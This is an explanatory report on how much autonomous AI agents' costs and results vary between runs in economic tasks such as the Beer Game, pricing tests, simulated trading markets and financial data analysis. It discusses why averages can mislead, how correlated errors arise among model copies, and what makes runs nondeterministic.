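# Reliability of autonomous AI agents in economic decisions: average results, worst cases and variation between runs

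## Background: agents, runs and the distribution of outcomes

An autonomous AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that uses software tools in a loop and chooses each step itself. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as keeping a shop in stock at the lowest cost. The agent then checks the inventory, writes to a supplier, places an order, sees what arrives and decides what to do next. Businesses plan to use this kind of software. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) cites Visa's vision of agents that buy on a customer's behalf and JPMorgan Chase's plan to use AI for shareholder votes.

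An agent that does such work well on average may still sometimes do it badly under the same conditions and with the same instructions. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. The best configuration cut average costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students, but out-of-the-box agents occasionally placed orders that drove total costs very high. Reliability here means how much one agent's results on one job vary, and how bad the worst results are.

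### Agents and runs

In *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out some of them. For example, a reordering script that asks a model for a demand forecast and then applies a formula is a workflow. If the model decides whether to look at the sales record, whom to buy from and when to stop, it is an agent. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and they warn that agents' autonomy brings higher costs and errors that can compound. A user who chooses an agent for its flexibility therefore also accepts some unreliability.

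The model is only one part of an agent. Developers surround it with code that gives it memory, a browser or access to a payment system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and its scaffolding together. A reliability figure measured with one memory tool may therefore not apply to the same model with a different one.

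A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete execution of a task by an agent. Each run produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and which tools it called, and an outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The transcript may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For an agent that handles money, the outcome is the final balance.

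### Economic decision tasks

An economic decision task here means a series of repeated choices about money or goods, scored by cost or profit. In the EconEvals pricing test, for example, an agent sets prices for up to ten products in each of 100 periods, and learns in the next period how much it sold and earned. It does not know how customers respond to price, and their response changes over time in a regular pattern that the agent has to discover. The score is the agent's total profit in the last 50 periods divided by the profit that perfect pricing would have earned in those periods.

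The scoring rule determines whether a test penalises erratic behaviour. Fish and colleagues also built a procurement test, in which the agent proposes a purchase plan in each period and only its best plan determines the score. An agent could propose 99 terrible plans and one perfect plan and receive full marks. The same erratic behaviour would ruin its score in the pricing test, where each of the last 50 periods counts. A real purchasing department is more like the pricing test in this respect, because it pays for all of its orders.

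Most real tasks also have delayed effects, which allow small mistakes to grow. The pricing test is easier in this respect, because a bad price in period 60 reduces that period's profit but doesn't affect demand in period 61. In the Beer Game, a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive, so an agent that orders too much this week will still be paying to store the surplus several weeks later and will be making its next decisions from a worse position.

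### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier tokens. Suppose a model is filling in an order quantity and gives "40" a probability of 70% and "60" a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, it will order 60 units 30% of the time. That share falls to about 16% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 40% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model orders 40.

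Runs can still differ at temperature 0, although in principle they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences mainly to the load on the server. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds slightly differently in a different order, and this is occasionally enough to change which token is ranked most likely. Many users also can no longer set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's interface, for example, rejects any request that changes the temperature of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 from the default.

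This may not matter much for a single answer, but an agent makes hundreds of such draws in a run, and each one becomes part of the text used to make the next.

### Two agents, one average

Because runs differ, an agent's result on a task is a distribution, meaning the set of possible outcomes and how often each occurs. An invented example shows what the usual summary figures measure. Two agents do the purchasing for the same small firm, and each run covers one month. Agent A costs the firm 1,000 in every run. Agent B costs it 800 in 19 runs out of 20 and 4,000 in the remaining run.

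| Measure | Meaning | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total cost of all runs, divided by their number | 1,000 | 960 |
| Median | Cost of the middle run, with the runs in order of cost | 1,000 | 800 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 0 | about 697 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0% | about 73% |
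| 95% quantile | Lowest cost that at least 95% of runs do not exceed | 1,000 | 800 |
| 99% quantile | Lowest cost that at least 99% of runs do not exceed | 1,000 | 4,000 |

B is better by 4% on the mean and by 20% on the median. The median does not reflect the expensive run and would be the same even if that run cost 4 million.

The standard deviation does take notice. B's good runs lie 160 below the mean and its bad run lies 3,040 above it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often they occur gives

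$$0.95 \cdot 160^2 + 0.05 \cdot 3040^2 = 486{,}400,$$

which is the variance, and its square root is about 697. The one bad run supplies 95% of that variance. What the standard deviation lacks is a sense of direction. An imaginary agent that cost 1,120 in 19 runs and somehow *earned* 2,080 in the twentieth would have the same mean and the same standard deviation as B, and nobody would worry about it.

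The CV expresses the spread relative to the mean, which allows comparison between a firm that spends thousands and one that spends millions. It works well for costs, which stay well above zero, but poorly for profits. A mean profit close to zero makes the CV very large whatever the agent does, and a negative mean makes it meaningless.

Quantiles measure the bad end of the distribution directly, provided the chosen quantile is extreme enough. B's 95% quantile is 800, the same as its best run, but its 96% quantile is 4,000. A manager who asked for the 95% quantile, a common choice, would see no sign of the 4,000 run. That run is a tail event, a rare outcome far on the bad side of the distribution. There is no natural cut-off for "rare" or "far", so whoever runs the test has to pick one, preferably based on what loss the firm could not absorb.

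If the firm uses B for a year and the months are independent, the chance that all 12 go well is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one bad month. A single bad month brings the year's cost to 12,800, against 12,000 for A. So B is cheaper in expectation (11,520 a year) but has only a 54% chance of being cheaper in any particular year. Independence is also a generous assumption, because an agent that carries its stock, debts and notes from one month into the next could well have its bad months in clusters.

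### Three kinds of variation

Suppose the firm has 20 results from agent B, of which 19 are 800 and one is 4,000. The firm cannot tell from these figures alone what produced the 4,000. There are at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

A failure rate of one in twenty may reflect run-to-run variance, the main subject of this report. The agent starts from the same point each time, with the same product and the same customers, but the results differ, and any run has a one in twenty chance of going wrong.

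The variation may instead be between tasks. If the 20 results cover 20 different products and B fails every time on one of them, say frozen fish, then B is perfectly consistent. The firm could have a person buy the fish and keep B for the other products, where its result is 800. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so a single average over a set of tasks mixes the difficulty of the tasks with the consistency of the agent.

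The third possible cause is an outside event. Demand tripled in one of the 20 months, and any buyer, human or machine, would have had high costs that month. The remedy in this case is a reserve of stock or cash, and a different agent might do no better.

To tell these apart one has to hold things still. Fixing the task removes the differences between tasks. Fixing the demand path, which is the sequence of customer demands in a simulation, removes this part of the outside world, and whatever spread remains must come from somewhere else, chiefly from the agent's own decisions. Long and colleagues do this in the Beer Game, and find that costly instability remains. In symbols, with $C$ for the cost of a run on a given task and $D$ for the demand path, the variance splits into two parts:

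$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid D)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[C \mid D]).$$

The left-hand term is the spread between runs that face identical demand, averaged over demand paths. The right-hand term is how much the agent's average cost varies with demand. All of B's 486,400 belongs to the left-hand term if B fails at random, and to the right-hand term if B fails exactly when demand triples.

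Published results often don't separate these sources of variation. Fish and colleagues generated 12 random instances for each test and difficulty level and ran all the models on the same 12, so the comparison between models is fair. Their error bars show the spread across instances. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, averaged 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest procurement instances and fully solved 8 of the 12. Readers can't tell from an average over instances whether it would solve the same eight on a second attempt. In tests of customer service, a second language model often plays the customer, so some of the agent's apparent inconsistency may come from the simulated customer.

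### Why benchmarks report a single average

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the mean success rate is the dominant way to evaluate agents, and that a typical benchmark reports one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment.

The habit of reporting a single average score probably comes from the time before agents, when most tests of language models graded one answer to each question. Across a thousand separate questions, the share of correct answers is a sensible summary because chance variation largely averages out, a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, and every wrong answer counts the same. A single number also makes models easy to rank and, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, gives developers a clear target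 to optimise. Cost is another reason, since five runs of a long task cost about five times as much as one.

That reasoning mostly fails for agents that spend money, because their errors carry over from one step to the next and vary widely in size. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and two years of model releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violation in the customer-service tests was a wrong charge or refund. These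 results show that inconsistency is widespread, but they don't measure its financial cost, because the benchmarks use pass-or-fail tasks rather than months of trading.

Whether agent A or agent B has the higher success rate depends on the cost threshold the tester chooses. If success means a month that costs less than 900, B scores 95% and A scores zero. If the threshold is 1,500, A scores 100% and B still scores 95%. B's score would be the same if its bad month cost 40,000 instead of 4,000. A test that measures cost directly but runs each agent only once has a 95% chance of recording 800 for B and ranking it 20% cheaper than A.

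## When an average is enough and when it misleads

Agent B, the purchasing agent that costs 800 in 19 months out of 20 and 4,000 in the other, is a risky choice for a small firm. But a large chain can sensibly choose it over agent A, which costs 1,000 every month, based on the mean alone. Suppose the chain has 1,000 shops, gives each shop its own copy of B and pays every bill from one account. It should expect about 50 of the copies to cost 4,000 in a given month, and B is cheaper than A overall if no more than 62 do. The chance of that is about 96%, and with 10,000 shops B is close to certain to be cheaper.

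The chain benefits because good and bad results offset each other. Its total bill grows in proportion to the number of shops, $n$, but the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation therefore falls from 73% for one shop to 2.3% for 1,000. Insurers rely on the same effect, which also applies to plenty of work that a firm might hand to agents, such as approving refunds of a few dollars or reordering cheap parts.

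An average is enough only if the buyer can survive the bad results, each decision is small relative to the total, losses simply add up, and errors are independent. Economic tasks often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Cash limits, large stakes and steep losses

If one of the shops were a separate firm with 2,000 in the bank and 1,100 a month coming in before purchasing costs, agent A would leave it a profit of 100 every month. Agent B would leave it a profit of 300 in a good month and a loss of 2,900 in a bad one, for a higher average of 140. But a bad month in the first three would empty the account, and so would a second bad month at any point in the first year. With B, the firm would have about a 20% chance of failing within the year. If 1,000 such firms all chose B for its higher average, about 200 would close, and the profits of the other 800 would not be available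 to cover their losses.

The firm uses the same agent, B, that worked well for the chain. If the firm had 10,000 in the bank instead of 2,000, its chance of failing in the first year would be below 0.1%. Whether B is safe therefore depends on which business has to cover the losses from its mistakes.

An average can mislead even a wealthy buyer when one decision is much larger than the rest. Suppose the chain also has a central warehouse that buys as much as all 1,000 shops together, and another copy of B does that buying in one order. The chain now makes 1,001 purchasing decisions a month, but one of them accounts for half its spending. The spread of the total, relative to its mean, is the same as for four equal decisions.

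Some losses also grow faster than the error behind them. Suppose a shop sells 8 cases a week and pays 0.50 to store one case for one week. If it over-orders by 40 cases and buys nothing more until they are gone, the surplus costs 60 in storage. If it over-orders by 400, the surplus takes 50 weeks to clear and costs 5,100, which is 85 times as much for ten times the error. An agent that over-orders by 40 every time has the same average error as one that over-orders by 400 one time in ten and is otherwise exact, but the second agent's errors cost an average of 510 per order, compared with 60 for the first.

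Averaging costs instead of cases fixes that mistake, because the mean cost includes the 5,100. It doesn't help when the score leaves out part of the harm. A simulation that counts only storage and shortage costs will not record a supplier who stops delivering after three cancelled orders, or a bank that calls in a loan.

### Correlated errors

A firm that runs many copies of one agent is most likely to violate the last condition, independence. Let each of $n$ agents have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

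$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The standard deviation of the mean is $0.1\sigma$ for 100 independent agents but $0.46\sigma$ for 100 copies with $\rho = 0.2$. Adding more copies barely reduces it, because the variance of the mean cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$.

| Standard deviation of the mean, in units of σ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
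|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 agents | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The formula also implies that $n$ copies average out as well as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent agents. For 100 copies at $\rho = 0.2$, that is just under five. For the chain with 1,000 shops, the same correlation raises the standard deviation of the monthly cost per shop from 22 to 312. B still has an average advantage of 40 over A, but costs vary too much for that advantage to be visible in any single month.

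Each copy draws its words at random, and the effect of those separate draws mostly averages out, but the copies can still err together because they share everything else, including the model, the instructions and often the information they read. If a misprinted price list leads B to over-order, it will probably do so in most of the shops on the same morning. A test that repeats one scenario 1,000 times would never reveal this correlation, because the shared cause is the same in every run and shows up only as a worse (or better) average. The tester has to run many different scenarios and check whether the copies err in the same ones.

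### What studies of financial markets found

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this correlation among trading agents. They gave 64 market scenarios to seven language models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly one half between models. Pairs of more capable models correlated more strongly. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a firm that changes supplier to diversify may do little to reduce the correlation.

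The one half is best treated as a rough figure. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model and scenario, which removes some random variation and makes the models look more alike than single decisions would. They also removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that react sensibly to the same analyst's opinion still count as correlated. The link with capability rests on only 21 pairs, formed from seven models.

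In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues used actual copies. They filled a simulated market for one asset with traders that all ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Acting alike helped when the information was good. As copies replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. Then they gave every trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only copies in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% for all three models under neutral commentary.

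Agents that share a habit can crash a market even without false information. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three models traded a position and built simulated markets from those decisions. One model tended to sell when prices fell. In a simulated crash the size of the one in US markets in May 2010, adding 400 agents that behaved like this model deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. In a separate test with a fake headline, the market crashed in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order at nearly the same time.

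Forecasting studies report high correlations too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents bet on the answers to questions, and found that they were all right or all wrong together far more often than independent agents would be. Wang and Saxena, summarising earlier work, report that ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation near 0.7 in the formula above. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

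Part of that last result comes from how it was measured. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens, so their errors correlate completely even though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that what counts as "too much" agreement depends on the baseline, for instance on whether it allows for some questions being harder than others. This matters when deciding whether the models are to blame, but a firm that has bet on all the forecasts loses the same money either way.

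Other experiments found less uniform behaviour. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran asset markets in which every trader used the same model, and split their prediction errors into a common part and a part that differed between traders. During price bubbles, the traders partly converged on a wrong strategy, but clear differences between them remained, much as in experiments with people. *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes a game in which agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. In the same situation, some language-model agents withdrew and others stayed. Simpler programs that learned by trial and error tended to withdraw together, often too early.

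Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, even found AI traders less prone to follow the crowd than human professionals. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time and sees what others have bought and sold. In the version where traders could not be sure there was any news, four language models followed their own hint in 97% of decisions on average, against 51% for the professionals. This is compatible with the other results, because each trader had a separate hint, so traders who relied on their hints acted differently from one another. The models also shared an error, since following the crowd would have been more profitable in about 37% of the decisions and none of the four ever did it. When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable choice, 47% of their decisions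 followed the crowd. The models they used, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are fairly old.

The value of $\rho$ for copies of a model varies. It seems to be high when they all read the same information and much lower when each has its own. A retailer whose agents take their forecasts from one shared feed is closer to the first case. All of this trading evidence comes from simulations. In a market, the agents' own selling pushes the price down further, an effect a chain of shops would mostly not experience.

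### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, which business schools have used since the 1960s to teach supply-chain management, breaks several of the conditions. Its four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, each player decides only how many cases to order.

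The game is hard because of the delays and because only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't yet deliver costs 1.00 a week. The team's score is the sum of these costs over all four players and all weeks, and lower is better.

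A team that gets its orders badly wrong can't make up for it with the results of luckier teams. Its storage costs grow steeply, as in the example of the 400 surplus cases, and one player's panicked orders look like real demand to the next player. People who play the game usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a player is from the customer.

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of one language model and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with nothing changed between runs. They tested GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta and Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. None had a guardrail or special training for the game.

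| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The mean would have been enough to choose among these three models, because Qwen-3 4B is best in every column and its worst run cost less than the average run of either competitor. But the mean is a poor guide for budgeting once the model is chosen. A firm that budgeted the average of 1,585 for Qwen-3 4B would have needed 80% more in the worst of the 30 runs. With GPT-5 mini, the worst run cost more than double the average.

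The CV is no safer to rely on alone than the average, because a model can perform consistently badly. In 20-week games, the most consistent model that Long and colleagues tested was the older GPT-4o mini, with a CV of 13%. Its average cost was 7,093, more than three times that of GPT-5 mini over the same number of weeks.

### The human benchmark

The best-known claim from this work, that AI agents' costs were up to 80% below those of human teams, compares two averages. The eleven Georgia Tech student teams that count towards the 20-week benchmark had a mean cost of 3,207. The best AI configuration averaged 652, which is 80% less.

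But no student team had a result close to 3,207. Seven teams finished between about 700 and 2,000, and the other four between 4,700 and 8,800. Those four account for 76% of all the costs. The median team spent 1,735, and the CV across teams is about 93%, so the human average depends on tail events at least as much as any of the AI averages do. The choice of benchmark changes some of the conclusions:

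| Configuration (20 weeks) | Mean cost | Against the human mean (3,207) | Against the human median (1,735) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | −33% | +23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | −35% | +20% |
| Qwen | 728 | −77% | −58% |
| GPT-5 mini, shared demand and budget | 1,596 | −50% | −8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, shared demand and budget | 1,063 | −67% | −39% |
| Qwen, shared demand and budget | 652 | −80% | −62% |

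The claim about Qwen holds up. Its best configuration spent less on average than the best student team, which spent 695.50. The 80% saving was achieved with some help, because those agents all saw customer demand and had a spending limit, while in the classical game only the retailer sees demand. Without that help, the saving is still 77% on the mean and 58% on the median.

The claim for GPT-5 mini is weaker. Long and colleagues describe it as exceeding human performance without any additions, because its average cost was 33% below the human mean. Yet seven of the eleven student teams spent less than the model's average of 2,142. Comparing that average with the median team isn't perfectly fair either, because it includes the model's worst runs, while the median ignores how bad the worst teams were. Long and colleagues do not give medians for the models. GPT-5 mini beat the students' average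 mainly by avoiding costs as high as those of the worst teams, which is useful but different from playing better than a typical team.

Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth human team as an anomaly. It ran up costs of 208,920 in a game where customers buy 144 cases in total. Including it raises the human mean from 3,207 to about 20,350, but the median only from 1,735 to 1,880. It would also reverse the comparison with the older model, GPT-4o mini, whose costs were more than twice the human mean in the published results but would be 65% below it with the twelfth team included.

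Long and colleagues don't say why they left that team out. Doing so is defensible if someone mistyped an order or stopped taking the game seriously, but real purchasing departments also mistype orders. Estimates of how often people or machines produce disasters should include such results for both, while comparisons of typical play should use medians for both.

The same problem appears in the 25-week games, for which only seven student teams have results. One team's cost was 6,258.50 by week 20, which was high but not unusual, and it is included in the 20-week average. By week 25 its cost had reached 79,878.50, and Long and colleagues excluded it from the 25-week average. The other six teams have a mean cost of 6,239 and a median of 3,528. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, at 3,927 and 4,026, again fall between the median and the mean. Qwen-3 4B's average of 1,585 is almost the same as the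 best student team's cost.

Two details in the paper's appendix need correcting or explaining. It gives the 25-week human mean as 6,739, but the six results it lists average 6,239, so one digit is probably wrong. Correcting it only changes Qwen-3 4B's saving over 25 weeks from 76% to 75%. The text also attributes the 80% result to Qwen-3 4B, but the table containing the 652 figure names an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. This is probably a labelling error, because the table lists the model under reasoning models, which fits Qwen-3 4B better. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result would need to ask which model was used.

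### Do models vary less than people?

Even the CV of 93% for student teams doesn't show that people are less consistent than agents. Each team consists of different people, so their results vary with skill as well as luck, while an agent's 30 runs all use the same model. To get the equivalent figure for humans, one team would have to play the same game 30 times without learning from it.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared the two more directly and concluded that model-run supply chains are much more stable than human ones. They ran a 20-week Beer Game 32 times for each set-up, with customer demand drawn at random between 0 and 8 cases, and used data from earlier experiments at two universities for the human side. Their measure was the variance of orders. These are the results for players who could see only their own stage:

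| Players | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| Humans, UTD | 8,434 | 20 |
| Humans, UW-Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

People are between 20 and almost 300 times as erratic as the models when compared by means, but the gap nearly closes when compared by medians, and GPT-4.1 is slightly more erratic than the typical human player at UTD. The human means are so high because a small number of players placed extreme orders. The models had no players like that, which counts in their favour, but a typical model player was at most moderately steadier than a typical person.

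The mean misleads even more clearly in the human data. At UW-Madison, some players could also see stock levels across the whole supply chain. Their median order variance was 20, compared with 31 for players without this information, but their mean was 4,647, four times that of the other group. The medians suggest that sharing information makes people less erratic, and a rank-based test narrowly supports this ($p = 0.048$), whereas the means alone would suggest that it makes them far more erratic.

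Jiang and colleagues do not really contradict Long and colleagues. They seem to measure how much one player's orders vary from week to week within a game, while Long and colleagues compare the same week across different runs. An agent that ordered a steady 4 cases a week in one run and a steady 12 in the next would get a perfect score of zero on the first measure but look very unreliable on the second.

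## Where differences between runs begin and how they grow

Two runs that start from the same conditions stay identical until one decision differs. In some tasks that first difference hardly matters, but in the Beer Game, 16 extra cases ordered in week 3 can leave the factory with 88 cases of unsold beer for more than half the game. The final gap between runs depends on how often decisions differ and how far each difference spreads.

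### Sampling and rounding

The most familiar source of differences between runs is the random draw of each token. Even an agent that strongly favors one choice will eventually make another. In a 25-week Beer Game, the four players place 100 orders in total. If each player places its most likely order 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 0.6% of games contain no departures. The remaining games differ in which orders depart from the most likely choice and by how much.

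Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not the rounding differences that come with changing server load. In an extreme example of how the order of operations affects rounding, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because its number format can't hold the 0.1 alongside such a large number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Running exactly the same batch of requests through a language model twice gives the same result, but a customer can't repeat a batch this way because it also contains other customers' requests.

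Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking a large Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. Rounding can only change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely, so it matters most when an agent has no clear preference, for example between ordering 40 and 60 cases.

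The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed the model. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A firm that runs its own model might accept the slower speed, since getting the same answer each time makes errors much easier to reproduce and investigate.

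Reproducible behaviour can still be bad. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may answer differently when the date changes or two lines of the stock report swap places. A tester who runs such an agent 1,000 times on one scenario will get the same cost each time and learn nothing about its worst cases.

### Replies from outside the model

An agent can also make the same choice in two runs and get different replies. If another language model plays the supplier, it may answer the same email with a price of 1.10 per case in one run and 1.40 in the next. A web search may return different pages, or a payment system may time out. The agent then has good reason to decide differently, because it has different facts. Recording the replies from one run and playing them back in the others removes this source of variation, but only until an agent asks a question that the recording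 doesn't cover.

In the Beer Game, a program calculates stock and deliveries exactly, so the game needs no simulated supplier of this kind. But each player's partners are also language models. If the retailer happens to sample "20" instead of "4", the wholesaler receives an order for 20 cases and can't tell whether it reflects customer demand.

### Open choices of method

Instructions usually state a goal and leave the method open. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, measured how much this matters in data analysis. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same 7 billion records of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent had to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed between 2015 and 2024, write its own code and report an annual rate of change. Of these agents, 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6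 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, all at temperature 1. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from each other because some had read each other's files in a trial run. Any difference between two agents on the same model therefore came from sampling.

One hypothesis concerned the fund's daily trading volume. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. The fund's price more than doubled over the decade, so both answers are right for the measure used. Agents who used the same measure almost agreed, and the choice of measure explains 95% of the variance in the answers.

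| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Range of the middle half of estimates (percentage points) | Main choice behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Which statistic stands for efficiency |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain levels |
| Realised spread | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight the trades |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares |
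| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain levels |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which statistic stands for price impact |

A precise instruction can lead agents to the same result. The task defined the quoted spread as the best asking price minus the best bid, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, at nearly the same rate. The median for trading volume is a poor summary because it reflects only the larger group's answer, and 60 agents found the opposite.

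Using a single model would have left most of the variation in the volume estimates. The choice of model explains only 8.5% of their variance, and the rest comes from differences between runs of the same model. The Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares, and the Opus agents split 80 to 20. The choice of model mattered more for how agents measured market efficiency. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a different statistic, the variance ratio.

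The agents also often changed their choices. After reading written reviews of their reports, 42% changed a measure, but the estimates remained as far apart as before. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Four of the five used the same kind of measure for price impact. Nearly all the agents adopted it, and the range of estimates shrank by 80%. The five reports were split on how to measure volume. After seeing them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars, and the range of estimates did not shrink.

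Other studies have compared how much AI agents and people vary. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on an earlier project where 164 human teams analysed trades in European stock futures. Those teams estimated trends in several ways, whereas all 150 AI agents fitted a straight line over time. Menkveld's *AI "Errors"* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, which gives AI agents the same instructions as the 164 teams. According to Gao and Xiao, the 158 runs of GPT-5.2 in that study used a narrow set of methods, but those agents wrote their code in one attempt without seeing the data, which may have limited their choices. Serafin Grundl compared AI agents with human economists on the same tasks of estimating cause and effect. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the medians were generally similar and the agents' estimates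 varied substantially, but the human estimates had wider tails.

Repeated runs of an AI agent can disagree about the direction of an effect almost as much as human analysts do, but this varies by agent. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared 20 human teams with 20 runs of Claude Code and 20 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a question about immigration and social policy. Among the human estimates, 22% were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive. The Codex estimates were similarly split, with 23% negative and 16% positive. The Claude Code estimates showed much less disagreement, with 19% negative and only 4% positive.

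Results vary less when the method is fixed. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the same two kinds of agent each repeated the analyses of 54 published papers three times. Claude Code's accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.5%, and Codex's from 58.4% to 65.3%. This fits the idea that much of the variation between runs comes from choices left to the agent, although average accuracy can stay steady even if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

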